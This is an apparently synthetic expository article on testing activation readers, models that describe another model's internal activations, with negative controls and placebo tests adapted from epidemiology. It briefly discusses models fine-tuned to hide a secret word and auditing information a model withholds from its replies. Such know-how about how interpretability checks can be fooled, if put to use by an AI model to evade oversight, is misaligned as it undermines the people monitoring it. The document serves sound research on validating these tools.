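# Negative controls and placebo tests for tools that read the internal activations of language models

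## What activation readers do and how they can be right without reading

An activation reader is a language model that receives the internal activations of another language model and describes them, or answers questions about them, in ordinary words. Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes between its input text and its output, and people can't interpret them by looking. A tool that turned them into English would help anyone who wants to know what a model has worked out but not written down. It would especially help safety researchers, because information that a model withholds from its replies may still be present in its activations. Researchers have published several such readers since 2024. Checking whether a reader's answer came from the activations is a separate problem. One approach borrows negative controls from epidemiology, which are tests where a sound instrument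 should find nothing, so a positive result reveals a fault.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested a reader on a model that had been fine-tuned (trained further on a small, special set of data) to play the game Taboo. The model gives hints about a secret word, in this case "tree", but never says it. They ran the model on a prompt that did not contain the word, copied its activation at the point where its reply was about to begin, and passed that activation to the reader, a second model, along with a question about the secret word. The reader answered "tree".

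The correct answer "tree" does not by itself show that the reader got the word from the activation. The question revealed that there was a secret word, "tree" is a common noun, and a model that has to name some word will probably name a common one. Across all twenty Taboo models, the reader named the right word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. If the twenty words all differ, answering "tree" every time would score 5%, so repeating one guess cannot explain the result. In a companion test, the reader had to say whether a model took its user to be male or female, and there always giving the same answer can be right half the time. Many of the questions that people put to readers are more like this second test.

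### Activations, layers and injection

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds the result of a computation to each vector. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model often used in this research, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 activations.

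Layers also move information between tokens, but only from earlier ones to later ones. The activation at the last word of a paragraph can therefore contain a lot of information about the whole paragraph. This makes a single activation worth reading, but it also causes many of the problems described below.

The reader is usually a copy of the target model, which is the model under examination. It gets a question prompt containing a placeholder token that has no meaning of its own. At a chosen layer, the experimenter's software puts the target model's activation in the placeholder's position. This step is called injection. From that layer on, the reader processes the activation as though a word in its prompt had produced it.

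It is not obvious that this should work, since the activation may come from layer 15 of one model and go into layer 3 of another. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) hypothesizes that all the layers share something like a common format because every layer adds to the same running vector.

### Readers that need no training

The simplest readers are ordinary language models with a well-chosen prompt. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) runs the target model on a text and copies out one activation. If the reader is a different model, a mapping converts the activation to the reader's format. The method then runs the reader on a second prompt that contains a placeholder, replaces the placeholder's activation at a chosen layer with the copied one, and lets the computation finish.

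The output depends on the second prompt. One version lists words, each repeated, and ends with the placeholder, which leads the reader to name the token it has received. Another reads "The capital of X is", with the activation in place of X. Ghandeharioun and colleagues read the last word of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers and got first Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander.

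They also state the method's main limit, which is that the layers after the injection can add information that the activation did not hold. Suppose the activation comes from the word "France" and the reader completes the sentence with "Paris". The target model may have already retrieved the capital, or the activation may have held only "France" and the reader's later layers supplied the rest. Moving the activation into a new prompt ensures that nothing more leaks in from the original text, but it does not stop the reader from adding facts of its own.

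SelfIE appeared at about the same time and works in much the same way. Chen and colleagues put five copies of the placeholder into a prompt that asks for a summary of "the message", overwrite all five at layer 3, and let the reader write the summary. In one test, the target model read a series of actions from a text-based game, and the reader had to pick which of two states an object was now in. It was right 60% to 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. This was about as good as a probe (a small classifier trained directly on activations) that had seen 100 labelled examples.

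Chen and colleagues noticed that a reader tends to run on. Given an activation, it might write "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", and it is unclear whether the activation held the whole statement or only the mountain. So they score each word of the output by a difference in probability:

relevancy = P(word | prompt, earlier words, activation injected) − P(word | prompt, earlier words, nothing injected)

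After "Mount Everest is a popular", the word "tourist" is likely with or without the activation, so its score is near zero. "Everest" should score high. This scoring is a small control experiment that removes the activation to see which parts of the answer depend on it.

### Readers trained on questions and answers

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) train a reader to answer open-ended questions about activations, the task that gives the paper its name. In their training method, Latent Interpretation Tuning, they give the target model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, followed by an ordinary conversation. They collect activations from layer 15, inject them at the bottom of the reader, and fine-tune the reader to answer questions such as what tone the assistant will take.

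A reader that receives the activations over the instruction itself can answer just by recovering the word "pirate". Pan and colleagues therefore withhold those activations in part of the training data and supply only the ones over the conversation, which carry traces of the instruction because activations at later tokens depend on earlier tokens. This makes the shortcut harder, but the answer still appears in plain text a few lines earlier in the target model's input.

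Activation oracles, the readers in the Taboo case, extend this recipe to more kinds of data. The question prompt states which layer the activations came from, then has one placeholder per activation, then the question: for a film review, "Is this a positive sentiment?" Injection takes place after the reader's second layer, by addition:

h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

Here h is the reader's own activation at the placeholder, v is the vector from the target model, and the bars stand for length. Dividing v by its length and multiplying by the length of h makes the two equally long before they are added. If h has length 10 and v has length 250, v shrinks by a factor of 25. The reader receives the direction of v but not its size, which is useful when vectors come from layers with very different typical sizes. A vector of zeros has no direction, so an experimenter who wants to run the reader with nothing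 injected must skip the step.

Karvonen and colleagues chose addition after trying replacement, the method of Pan and colleagues. With replacement at this layer, the activations at the placeholder positions grew 100,000-fold during training. Their version for Claude Haiku 3.5 uses replacement, but at an earlier layer and with a fixed scale.

The training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

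- 600,000 examples of context prediction. The reader gets one or more activations from a web page or a chat log and must produce the tokens that came just before them or just after them.
- 336,000 yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing classification datasets, on matters such as sentiment, verb tense and whether a statement is true.
- 64,000 questions about the target model's instructions, from the dataset of Pan and colleagues.

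The right answers in this list all come from texts or from labels on texts, because nobody has measurements of the target model's state to train on.

Context prediction, the largest part of the training data, raises the biggest worry because it directly trains text inversion. In text inversion, the reader rebuilds the target model's input text from its activations and answers from that text. It need not write the text out, since a rough reconstruction within its layers is enough. About half of the 600,000 context-prediction examples require the reader to state the words that preceded an activation, so training strengthens whatever helps it recover them. Karvonen and colleagues never ask for the same tokens whose activations they inject, which rules out plain copying, but recovering neighbouring words is a harder form of inversion. They also saw that a reader given activations over a whole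 text could solve many of the classification tasks by inversion, so they used single activations in two-thirds of the classification examples.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, which describes attempts to apply these readers to safety-relevant tasks, shows how this spoils an evaluation. In its example, a target model working through a problem is about to backtrack, and the text just before that point mentions modular arithmetic. The reader reports that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic. It may have detected that uncertainty, or it may have picked up the nearby words "modular arithmetic" and put "is uncertain about" in front of them.

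### A reader that must rebuild the activation

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a system that explains activations without being given a question. Its two parts, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor estimates the original activation from the description alone. If the description has captured what was in the activation, the estimate should be close to the original.

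The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE. With h for the activation, ĥ for the reconstruction and h̄ for the average activation,

FVE = 1 − (mean of |h − ĥ|²) / (mean of |h − h̄|²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a reconstructor that always returned the average activation would score 0.

Training has two stages. A newly copied verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text and list what a language model would be attending to at the end of each. They then trained the verbalizer to produce those lists from the matching activations, which brings FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes descriptions, each description receives a higher reward the closer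 its reconstruction is to the original activation, and training makes the better descriptions more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions during this stage. The finished systems reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The method is attractive mainly because nobody has to supply correct answers in the second stage. In the first stage, Claude Opus 4.5 supplied them after seeing the text but never the activation, so the verbalizer starts by learning to produce a commentary on a text. The second-stage reward does not rule out inversion either, since a faithful copy of the input would also help the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions sometimes quote the input word for word, though they also make false statements about it. A description cannot copy the whole input when the input exceeds the description's length limit, but it can still summarise it.

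### Four routes to a right answer

Apart from chance in the choice of words, a reader's answer can depend only on the question prompt, the injected vector, and the reader's own weights, which store what it learned in training. Reading the target model's state is one way to get a correct answer from these, and there are at least four others.

Text inversion uses the vector only as an imperfect copy of the input text. Suppose the target model is given "Add the juice of two lemons and stir", and someone asks the reader what the model is thinking about. The answer "A recipe with lemon" is correct, but anyone who had seen the sentence would have said the same, and the person asking has usually seen it because they typed it in.

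After recovering the input text from an activation (inversion), a reader can often answer questions from its own knowledge. For example, if the target model is given "Marie Curie was born in" and the reader is asked which city the target would name, the reader can recover the name and correctly answer "Warsaw" from its own weights. If someone had retrained the target to answer "Kraków", the reader might well have still said "Warsaw". *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) centres its critique on this possibility. A reader that starts as a copy of its target has nearly all of the target's knowledge, so the two will agree on general facts whatever the activation contains. In the paper's tests, a model given the text but no activation did about as well on such facts as the readers did.

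A reader can also draw its answer from cues in the question. If asked "Is the model worried that the bridge will not bear the load?", it can reply "Yes, it doubts the bridge's load limit" by rearranging the question's words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who also trained question-answering readers, found that simple rewordings changed their scores by as much as ten points either way. One pair of wordings was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second contains the answer an auditor hopes for. They count it as an advantage of their verbalizer that it gets no question, and so no such hint.

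A reader can give a default answer without using the vector or the details of the question. If 70 of 100 test statements are true, a reader that always replies "yes" scores 70%. Some defaults are easy to spot because they are wrong. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a reader asked what number the target model was about to give for an arithmetic problem answered "the number 10" when the true answers were −8,369, 909 and 138. Vague defaults are harder to spot. The same write-up classed 49.4% of the reader's replies on a varied set of reasoning problems as generic. A typical one said that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which fits almost any model partway through a calculation. Training encourages default answers because activation oracles never learn to express doubt and will usually answer even when they have very little information.

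A single answer can combine these routes. In the Curie example, the activation supplies the name and the reader's own weights supply the city. The answer would fail without the activation, but it is not evidence of what the target model believes.

### Three claims about a right answer

Saying that a reader "reads" a model can mean any of three claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

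The weakest requirement is that the answer changes when a different vector is injected. Chen and colleagues' relevancy score measures this word by word. Default answers and answers built entirely from the question fail this test, while text inversion passes easily. A reader can also pass merely because the substitute vector is so unlike a real activation that the reader breaks down and its answer changes.

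A stronger claim is that the answer carries privileged information, meaning information in the target model's internal state that its visible text does not reveal. Li and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires that black-box methods, such as prompting the target model, cannot recover the information. The secret word in Taboo plausibly qualifies under the first definition, since it appears nowhere in the prompt and the reader never trained on the fine-tuned model. It qualifies under the stricter definition only if no prompt could have made the model reveal it.

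Auditors usually care whether the answer is true of the target model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explained in its account of activation oracles how an answer can be well founded and still be false of the model. A target model may have registered several details about its user without combining them. A reader trained to guess where users come from might combine them itself and report that the model believes the user is Irish. The report depends on the activation, and the user may be Irish, but the model held no such belief. The reverse also happens, because a stock reply that the model is uncertain can be true of the model without depending on the activation.

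A report can correctly describe what an activation contains without showing whether the model uses that information. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that methods such as Patchscopes and LatentQA mainly reveal what someone can decode from an activation, and that the model may not use it afterwards. If a reader reports that a model took its user for a child, and the model then refuses a request, researchers would need to change the activation and observe the reply to connect the two.

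## How epidemiologists use negative controls

Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, often have to find out whether a result came about for the reason they suspect. The same problem arises when an activation reader gives right answers. Epidemiologists' main check, the negative control, comes from the laboratory. To test whether a drug kills cells, a biologist adds the drug, dissolved in alcohol, to one dish and plain alcohol to another. The second dish leaves out only the drug, so if the cells die in both, the experiment gives no reason to blame the drug. Biologists may instead inactivate the key ingredient, or measure something that it can't affect. In each case, any effect that still appears must have another cause.

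Epidemiologists usually can't set up a control the way a laboratory can. In an observational study, they record what people chose to do or what their doctors prescribed, then compare their health afterwards. People who get vaccinated differ from people who don't, and medical records miss many of the differences. A trait that influences both vaccination and later health is a confounder, and it can make a useless vaccine look protective. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularised a way to detect this bias in *Negative controls: a tool for detecting confounding and bias in observational studies* (2010). Epidemiologists can search the data they already have for a negative control, which is a comparison that should show no effect unless bias is present.

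### Two conditions and a causal diagram

The exposure in a study is the treatment, habit or substance whose effect is in question, and the outcome is whatever it might change. A negative-control outcome takes the place of the real outcome, and a negative-control exposure takes the place of the real exposure. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, restate the two conditions that Lipsitch and colleagues set:

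- No causal link. The real exposure must not cause the negative-control outcome, and the negative-control exposure must not cause the real outcome.
- The same sources of bias. Whatever distorts the association of interest must also distort the association with the control.

The researcher then repeats the original analysis with the substitute. Any association that appears can't be causal, so it points to bias, and the same bias has probably affected the main result. The second condition, that the substitute be subject to the same bias, is easy to neglect. Flu vaccination has no effect on the colour of a person's front door, but finding no association between them wouldn't rule out confounding by health, because health doesn't affect door colour either.

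Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology*, draw a diagram in which arrows stand for causes. Arrows run from health-seeking behaviour, which is unmeasured, to flu vaccination, hospitalisation for flu, hospitalisation for injury, and attendance at an annual check-up. Another arrow, from vaccination to hospitalisation for flu, represents the effect under study. Hospitalisation for injury is a negative-control outcome because no arrow runs to it from vaccination, so if vaccinated people are hospitalised for injury less often, the association must come from health-seeking behaviour. The check-up is a negative-control exposure because no arrow runs from it to hospitalisation for flu.

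Routine check-ups exposed a bias of this kind during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Association of Influenza Vaccination With SARS-CoV-2 Infection and Associated Hospitalization and Mortality* reports that people vaccinated against flu had a 22% to 24% lower risk of coronavirus infection. But people who had attended a routine check-up in 2018–2019 also had a 15% lower risk of infection in 2019–2020, and an 18% lower risk of dying from it. A check-up before the pandemic can hardly have protected anyone against a new virus, so the researchers concluded that at least part of the flu vaccine's apparent benefit came from differences between people who get vaccinated and people who don't.

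Good negative controls often rely on facts about time or space that rule out a causal link. Shi and colleagues describe studies of air pollution and health that use later pollution levels as the control exposure, since later pollution can't affect earlier health. Researchers have also studied whether screening with a sigmoidoscope, a tube that reaches only the lower part of the colon, prevents deaths from colon cancer. Their negative-control outcome was death from tumours higher in the colon. The patients, disease and medical records are the same for both outcomes, but the tube can't reach the higher tumours, so screening can't prevent those deaths.

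### Flu vaccine before the flu season

Observational studies had reported that older people who got the flu vaccine were much less likely to die during the flu season than those who didn't. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2005) examined this finding in 72,527 people aged 65 and over, followed during an eight-year period. It compared the groups by relative risk, which is the risk among vaccinated people divided by the risk among unvaccinated people. A value of 1 means no difference, and 0.5 means vaccinated people had half the risk. The negative control was the time of year when hardly any flu is going around, because the vaccine can't prevent flu then.

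| Relative risk (95% confidence interval) | Before flu season | During flu season | After flu season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) |
| Hospitalisation for pneumonia or flu | 0.72 (0.59–0.89) | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) | 0.95 (0.85–1.07) |

Taken alone, the 0.56 would mean that the vaccine cut deaths during the season by 44%. But vaccinated people were already 61% less likely to die before the season began. The researchers attribute this to relatively healthy people being more likely to get the vaccine. Adjusting for the diagnoses in people's records moved the estimates further from 1 in all three periods, so it did not remove the bias. Shi and colleagues report that vaccinated people in this study also had fewer hospitalisations for injury, with a risk ratio of 0.83, which is almost the same as the vaccine's apparent effect on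 pneumonia and flu.

Dividing out the bias is valid only if the bias stays the same all year. The table suggests that it fades, perhaps because the frailest unvaccinated people die early. The division would also give 0.56 / 0.39 = 1.44, which would mean that the vaccine raised the risk of death by 44%. The control shows that there is a large bias, but not how much of it is left by midwinter.

A later study, *Effect of influenza vaccination on hospitalizations*, found that the vaccine did work, though modestly. It used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and hospital group, for members in Northern California aged 50 and over. Vaccinated members again had fewer hospitalisations for pneumonia and flu before the flu season began. The gap widened when flu arrived, and the researchers used that change to estimate that the vaccine reduced such hospitalisations by 8.5% among people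 aged 65 and over (95% confidence interval 3.3% to 13.5%). The failed control in the earlier study had correctly indicated bias, but it could not show that the vaccine was useless.

### Falsification end points and placebo tests

A researcher who picks controls after seeing the data can keep looking until one passes, or find reasons to dismiss one that fails. Prasad and Jena addressed this problem in *Prespecified falsification end points* (2013). "End point" is the medical term for an outcome that a study measures, and a falsification end point is a negative-control outcome. "Prespecified" means that before the analysis, the researchers name an outcome that the treatment should not affect and commit to counting an association with it as evidence against their own study. OHDSI's *Method Validity*, a textbook chapter from a research network that works with health records, treats these end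 points as one kind of negative control.

Social scientists call the same idea a placebo test. In *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe define it as a check for an association that should be absent if a study's assumptions hold but might be present if they fail. They reviewed 110 placebo tests from political science and sorted them by whether each one replaced the outcome, the treatment or the population of the original analysis.

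One study in their review, by Peisakhin and Rozenas, used all three kinds of placebo test to examine whether Russian television news had swayed voters in Ukraine's 2014 election. Districts with better reception of the news signal had voted more for pro-Russian parties, but the transmitters may have stood near people who already sympathised with Russia. So the researchers tested whether signal quality was related to the share of Russian speakers, which the broadcasts could not have changed (a placebo outcome). They also tested the signal for Russian sports channels, which used different transmitters (a placebo treatment), and found that better reception did not go with more pro-Russian votes. Among Ukrainians with satellite television, who did not depend on the ground signal (a placebo population), the quality of the news signal was unrelated to support for Russia.

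How much a placebo test should change confidence in a study depends on p₀, the chance that the test fails when the study is sound, and p₁, the chance that it fails when the study is flawed in the suspected way. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the study is sound by (1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁), and a failure multiplies them by p₀/p₁. Suppose that p₀ is 0.05 and the odds start out even. If p₁ is 0.8, a pass multiplies the odds by 4.75, which raises the probability that the study is sound from 50% to 83%. If p₁ is only 0.1, a pass raises it to 51%. Eggers and colleagues note that researchers often present passes as validation even when the test had little power to detect a flaw. They also mention "null-hacking", a form of selective reporting in which researchers steer their placebo analyses towards a null result.

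A placebo treatment is often correlated with the real treatment, so it can correlate with the outcome even when the study is sound. *Negative Control Falsification Tests for Instrumental Variable Designs* (Danieli, Nevo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a study of whether American food aid fuels conflict. That study used US wheat production as a stand-in for aid, since big harvests lead to more aid. Orange production is a possible placebo, because it depends on similar weather but the US doesn't send oranges as aid. Good weather increases both crops, though, so if wheat production affects conflict through aid, orange production will correlate with conflict too. The researcher has to hold wheat production constant and see whether orange production still predicts conflict. In the paper's survey of leading economics journals, only 24% of the papers with this kind of test reported doing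 so. The others used a test that a sound study will fail, given enough data.

### Empirical calibration

A single control can reveal a bias but gives a poor estimate of its size. In *Interpreting observational studies*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2013) used dozens of controls to measure how much error a method tends to produce. In one case, they tested whether the antidepressant sertraline causes bleeding in the upper gut by repeating a published study in a database of 11.2 million American patients. They compared the earlier drug use of people who had bled with that of similar people who had not. The odds ratio was 2.2, where 1 would mean no association, and the p-value was below 0.001. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme by chance if the drug has no effect.

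They then ran the same analysis on drugs not known to cause this kind of bleeding. A drug qualified if its official label did not mention the bleeding, a standard reference book did not list the drug as a cause, and the researchers found no study that showed a link. Sixty-seven drugs qualified, and 46 of them had enough data. If chance were the only source of error, about 5% of the 46, or two or three drugs, would look significant. Instead, 33 looked significantly harmful, and many had odds ratios as high as sertraline's.

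Empirical calibration turns these errors into a new standard of comparison:

1. Convert every odds ratio to its logarithm, so that no effect is 0. Each control drug i then has an estimate yᵢ with a standard error τᵢ, which measures the random error from having a limited number of patients.
2. Assume that each yᵢ varies randomly around that drug's own bias, and that the biases follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. An ordinary significance test assumes that every bias is exactly zero.
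3. Find the values μ̂ and σ̂ that make the observed control estimates most likely. Together they describe the empirical null distribution, which is the range of results to expect from this method when a drug does nothing.
4. Take the estimate of interest, y, with its standard error τ. If the drug has no effect, y consists of bias plus random error, so it comes from a normal distribution with mean μ̂ and variance σ̂² + τ².

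The calibrated p-value measures how unusual y would be in that distribution:

z = (y − μ̂) / √(σ̂² + τ²)

p = 2 · min(Φ(z), 1 − Φ(z))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For sertraline, y is the logarithm of 2.2, or 0.79, and the confidence interval implies that τ is about 0.07. An ordinary test divides y by τ, which gives a z of about 11, overwhelming evidence of harm. If, for example, the control drugs had a μ̂ of 0.4 and a σ̂ of 0.3, z would fall to 1.26 and p would rise to 0.21, which is no evidence of harm. Even unlimited data would lower p only to 0.20, because a larger sample shrinks τ but not σ̂.

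Schuemie and colleagues estimated that at least 54% of the significant findings in the published literature on medical treatments would lose their significance after calibration. Calibration can matter even when the average bias is close to zero. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* used 22 control outcomes, and their null distribution was centred on a hazard ratio of 1.023, close to the ideal of 1. Individual biases still varied enough that 10 of the 22 controls looked significant before calibration. None did afterwards, partly because the calibration was based on those same 22 outcomes. None of the eight skin diseases under study remained significant either.

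Calibration relaxes the second condition of Lipsitch and colleagues. No single control has to share its bias with the main result, as long as the whole set covers the relevant range. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* formally states the assumption that the bias in the new estimate must be exchangeable with the biases of the controls, meaning that it could just as well have been one of them.

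That assumption can fail for one question while holding for most others. In *A systematic approach to improving the reliability and scale of evidence*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2018) compared treatments for depression and produced 17,718 hazard ratios, calibrated using control outcomes. Their results matched four of five findings from randomised trials. The exception was bupropion, an antidepressant that causes fewer sexual problems than competing drugs in trials. In one insurance database, it appeared to raise the risk of reduced libido by 43% compared with sertraline, even after calibration. Clinical guidelines suggest bupropion for patients who have sexual side effects on other drugs, so people who already had such problems may have been more likely to take it. Few other outcomes would share this bias, so unrelated controls would not reveal it.

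### Ways a control can mislead

A negative control can fail even when the main result is unbiased, for instance because the control isn't truly negative. Injury was the standard negative-control outcome for flu vaccines until evidence emerged that older adults hospitalised with flu may be more likely to be hospitalised with an injury. If flu leads to injuries, a vaccine that prevents flu will also prevent some injuries, and the control will fail. *Relative Effectiveness of the MF59®‐Adjuvanted Influenza Vaccine*, a study of 4.3 million people, added seven other outcomes in response, including appendicitis, cataracts and nail disorders. Adding them after the fact was reasonable given the new evidence, but it gave up the protection of choosing controls in advance.

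The control analysis may also have a bias that the main analysis lacks. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) point out in *Negative controls* that confounding is only one possible source of a false association. Measurement error, missing data and the way people entered the study can also produce one, and they may affect only the control. Even when both analyses share a bias, it may be too small in the main one to matter.

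A passed control can be just as misleading, because two biases may cancel out. Suppose vaccinated people are healthier, which lowers their injury rate, but also go to hospital more readily with minor injuries, which raises their recorded rate. Vaccinated and unvaccinated people could then have the same number of recorded injuries. Deaths are recorded either way, so the difference in health would still bias the comparison of deaths. A control can also pass because it misses an important confounder or because the study is too small. Penning de Vries and Groenwold add that a large sample doesn't fully solve the problem, since a bias too small to detect in the control may correspond to a large one in the main result.

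Measurement error in a negative control weakens the test and can make a confounded association look causal. Researchers who study smoking in pregnancy often use the father's smoking as the negative-control exposure, because it reflects the same family circumstances but should have little direct effect on the fetus. However, information about the father's smoking often comes from the mother and is less accurate. Sanderson, Macdonald-Wallis and Davey Smith (2017), in *Negative control exposure studies in the presence of measurement error*, simulated a case in which neither exposure had any effect and a hidden confounder distorted both. With perfect measurement, each exposure showed the same false effect of 0.140, which a researcher would correctly attribute to confounding. When they misclassified 10% of the control exposures, the control's false effect fell to 0.093. At 50%, where the recorded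 value carries no information about the true one, it fell to zero. The main exposure still showed 0.140, so a researcher would have wrongly concluded that its effect was causal.

Negative controls are poor at finding biases that pull every estimate towards no effect, because a negative control should show no effect anyway. For these biases, Bots and colleagues suggest positive controls, where a known effect exists and a sound analysis should detect it.

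### Deciding in advance what counts as null

Epidemiologists often omit the reasoning readers need to judge a negative control. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls, of which 43.5% did not specify the type of bias the control was meant to detect. Only 4.3% explained why the control should share its bias with the variable of interest. Bots and colleagues advise researchers to name the suspected bias and its direction before the analysis, and to consider whether the control occurs often enough to show an effect. When there are several controls, averaging their results can hide biases in opposite directions. One suggestion is to rank the controls beforehand by how well they meet the conditions, and to give the most trustworthy ones the most weight if the results disagree.

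Researchers should also decide beforehand what result will count as null, because the choice can change whether a control passes. After the flu season, the relative risk of hospitalisation for pneumonia or flu was 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.07. This control passes if the interval only has to include 1, but it fails if the whole interval has to lie between 0.9 and 1.1, because a bias of 15% is still possible. The stricter rule resembles a proposal by Hartman and Hidalgo, which Eggers and colleagues discuss, to assume the flaw exists until researchers can reject that assumption with data.

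A researcher who wants to show that the real effect is larger than the placebo effect also has to compare the two directly. Gelman (2018) describes a common mistake in which researchers conclude that the main analysis is fine because the main estimate is statistically significant and the placebo estimate isn't. Suppose two independent samples give a main estimate of 0.30 and a placebo estimate of 0.15, each with a standard error of 0.12. The main estimate is 2.5 standard errors from zero and the placebo estimate is 1.25, so only the main estimate is significant. But the difference between them is 0.15, with a standard error of 0.17, so it could easily be due to chance.

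## Turning negative controls into tests of an activation reader

To apply negative controls to an activation reader, a researcher first assigns a role to each part of the experiment. The exposure is the injected activation, and the outcome is the reader's answer. The claim under test is that the answer came from information in the activation about the target model's state. The rival causes are the text given to the target model, the wording of the question, and what the reader learned in its own training, including knowledge and habits.

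The text is the closest thing to a confounder. It produces the model's state, but the same activation also roughly encodes the text itself, so a reader can answer from the encoded text and appear to have found the state. The question and the reader's training, by contrast, influence the answer without passing through the activation.

Unlike epidemiologists, who usually can't decide who gets vaccinated, an experimenter can inject any vector into a reader while holding the question and the reader fixed. Swapping activations at random is therefore a true experiment, and if the answers change by more than chance, the swap caused the change. But the experimenter can't as easily set the text and the state separately, because a single vector carries both. A swap can show that the vector affects the answers, but identifying which of its contents matter still requires the kind of reasoning that epidemiologists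 use.

No published work seems to apply the whole framework (stated conditions, placebo inputs, placebo questions and a pass mark fixed in advance) to activation readers, but parts of it exist. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a test of "activation sensitivity", which checks whether a reader relies on more than surface patterns in the tokens, and names text inversion as the main reason readers are hard to evaluate. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, use activations from unrelated prompts as a control. Other parts come from related research on language models.

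### Placebo inputs

A placebo input replaces the real activation with something that can't carry the information asked about but is otherwise as similar as possible. The candidates below are ordered from least to most similar to the real activation.

| Placebo input | What it shares with the real activation | Other reasons the score might fall |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | Nothing | The reader never met an empty placeholder in training |
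| Random vector of equal length | Length | No text produces such a direction |
| Covariance-matched random vector | Typical length and typical directions | No text produces such a combination |
| Activation from another prompt | Everything that real activations have in common | The topic, length or format differs |
| Activation from a matched prompt | Topic, length, format and token position as well | Whatever the matching missed |

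A vector of zeros does not provide an additional control for activation oracles, because matching its length for injection would require dividing by zero. If the software adds a tiny constant to the vector's length before dividing, the result is the same as no injection. Readers that replace the placeholder's activation can accept zeros, but this is more disruptive than leaving the placeholder untouched.

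An experimenter makes a random vector of equal length by drawing each number from a normal distribution and rescaling the result. *SteerCheck* (2026), a study of vectors added to a model to change its behaviour, notes that such a vector preserves only scale. Real activations do not spread evenly in all directions. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) compared pairs of real activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was 0.42, measured from a common reference point. Two random vectors with hundreds of numbers each would score close to 0.

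A covariance-matched vector imitates this pattern. The experimenter estimates the mean μ of many real activations and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how the numbers vary together. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations* used 32,000 activations for this. The placebo is then

v = μ + Lz, where LLᵀ = Σ

and z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. *SteerCheck* also tries a simpler version, a random direction confined to the eight directions in which activations vary most.

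A placebo can accidentally contain part of the input it is meant to replace. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) found this fault in earlier experiments that moved an activation towards a randomly chosen one. They computed the direction as the random activation minus the original, so every "random" direction included the original activation with its sign reversed. The paper proposes baselines that leave the original out. Placebos for readers that receive the difference between two models' activations may have the same fault if they still include one of the two activations.

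Unnatural inputs can also damage the receiving model, and a lower score then reflects that damage rather than missing information. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tried to pass a small model's activations to a larger one as it answered 396 multi-step questions. The larger model was not a trained reader, but the experiment included most of the placebo inputs in the table. With no injection, 8.84% of its replies contained the right answer. The score was the same when Zhang and Xin replaced its activations with identical copies to check that the software did no harm. Random vectors of the right length lowered the score to 0%, zeros to 0.25%, and activations from other questions to between 0.5% and 0.6%. The model had the full question in its prompt every time, so these vectors had stopped it from using information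 it already had.

Pairing the activations correctly made no visible difference to the score. Correctly paired activations scored 0.25% (one question out of 396), or 0.76% (three questions) after rescaling, while mismatched activations got about two questions right. Zhang and Xin nevertheless take the poor score of the mismatched activations as a sign that correct pairing matters.

Activations from other prompts are a gentler placebo for a trained reader, because the reader has learned to handle real activations. The experimenter shuffles them among the test items so that no item keeps its own. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) did the equivalent with written explanations in *Quality Without Usefulness*. They asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to choose which of four ranges contained the error of a household electricity forecast. The models got either no explanation, an explanation written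 for that forecast, or a placebo written for a different one.

| | No explanation | Real explanation | Placebo explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 45.0% | 47.9% | 45.8% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.81 | 3.95 | 3.90 |

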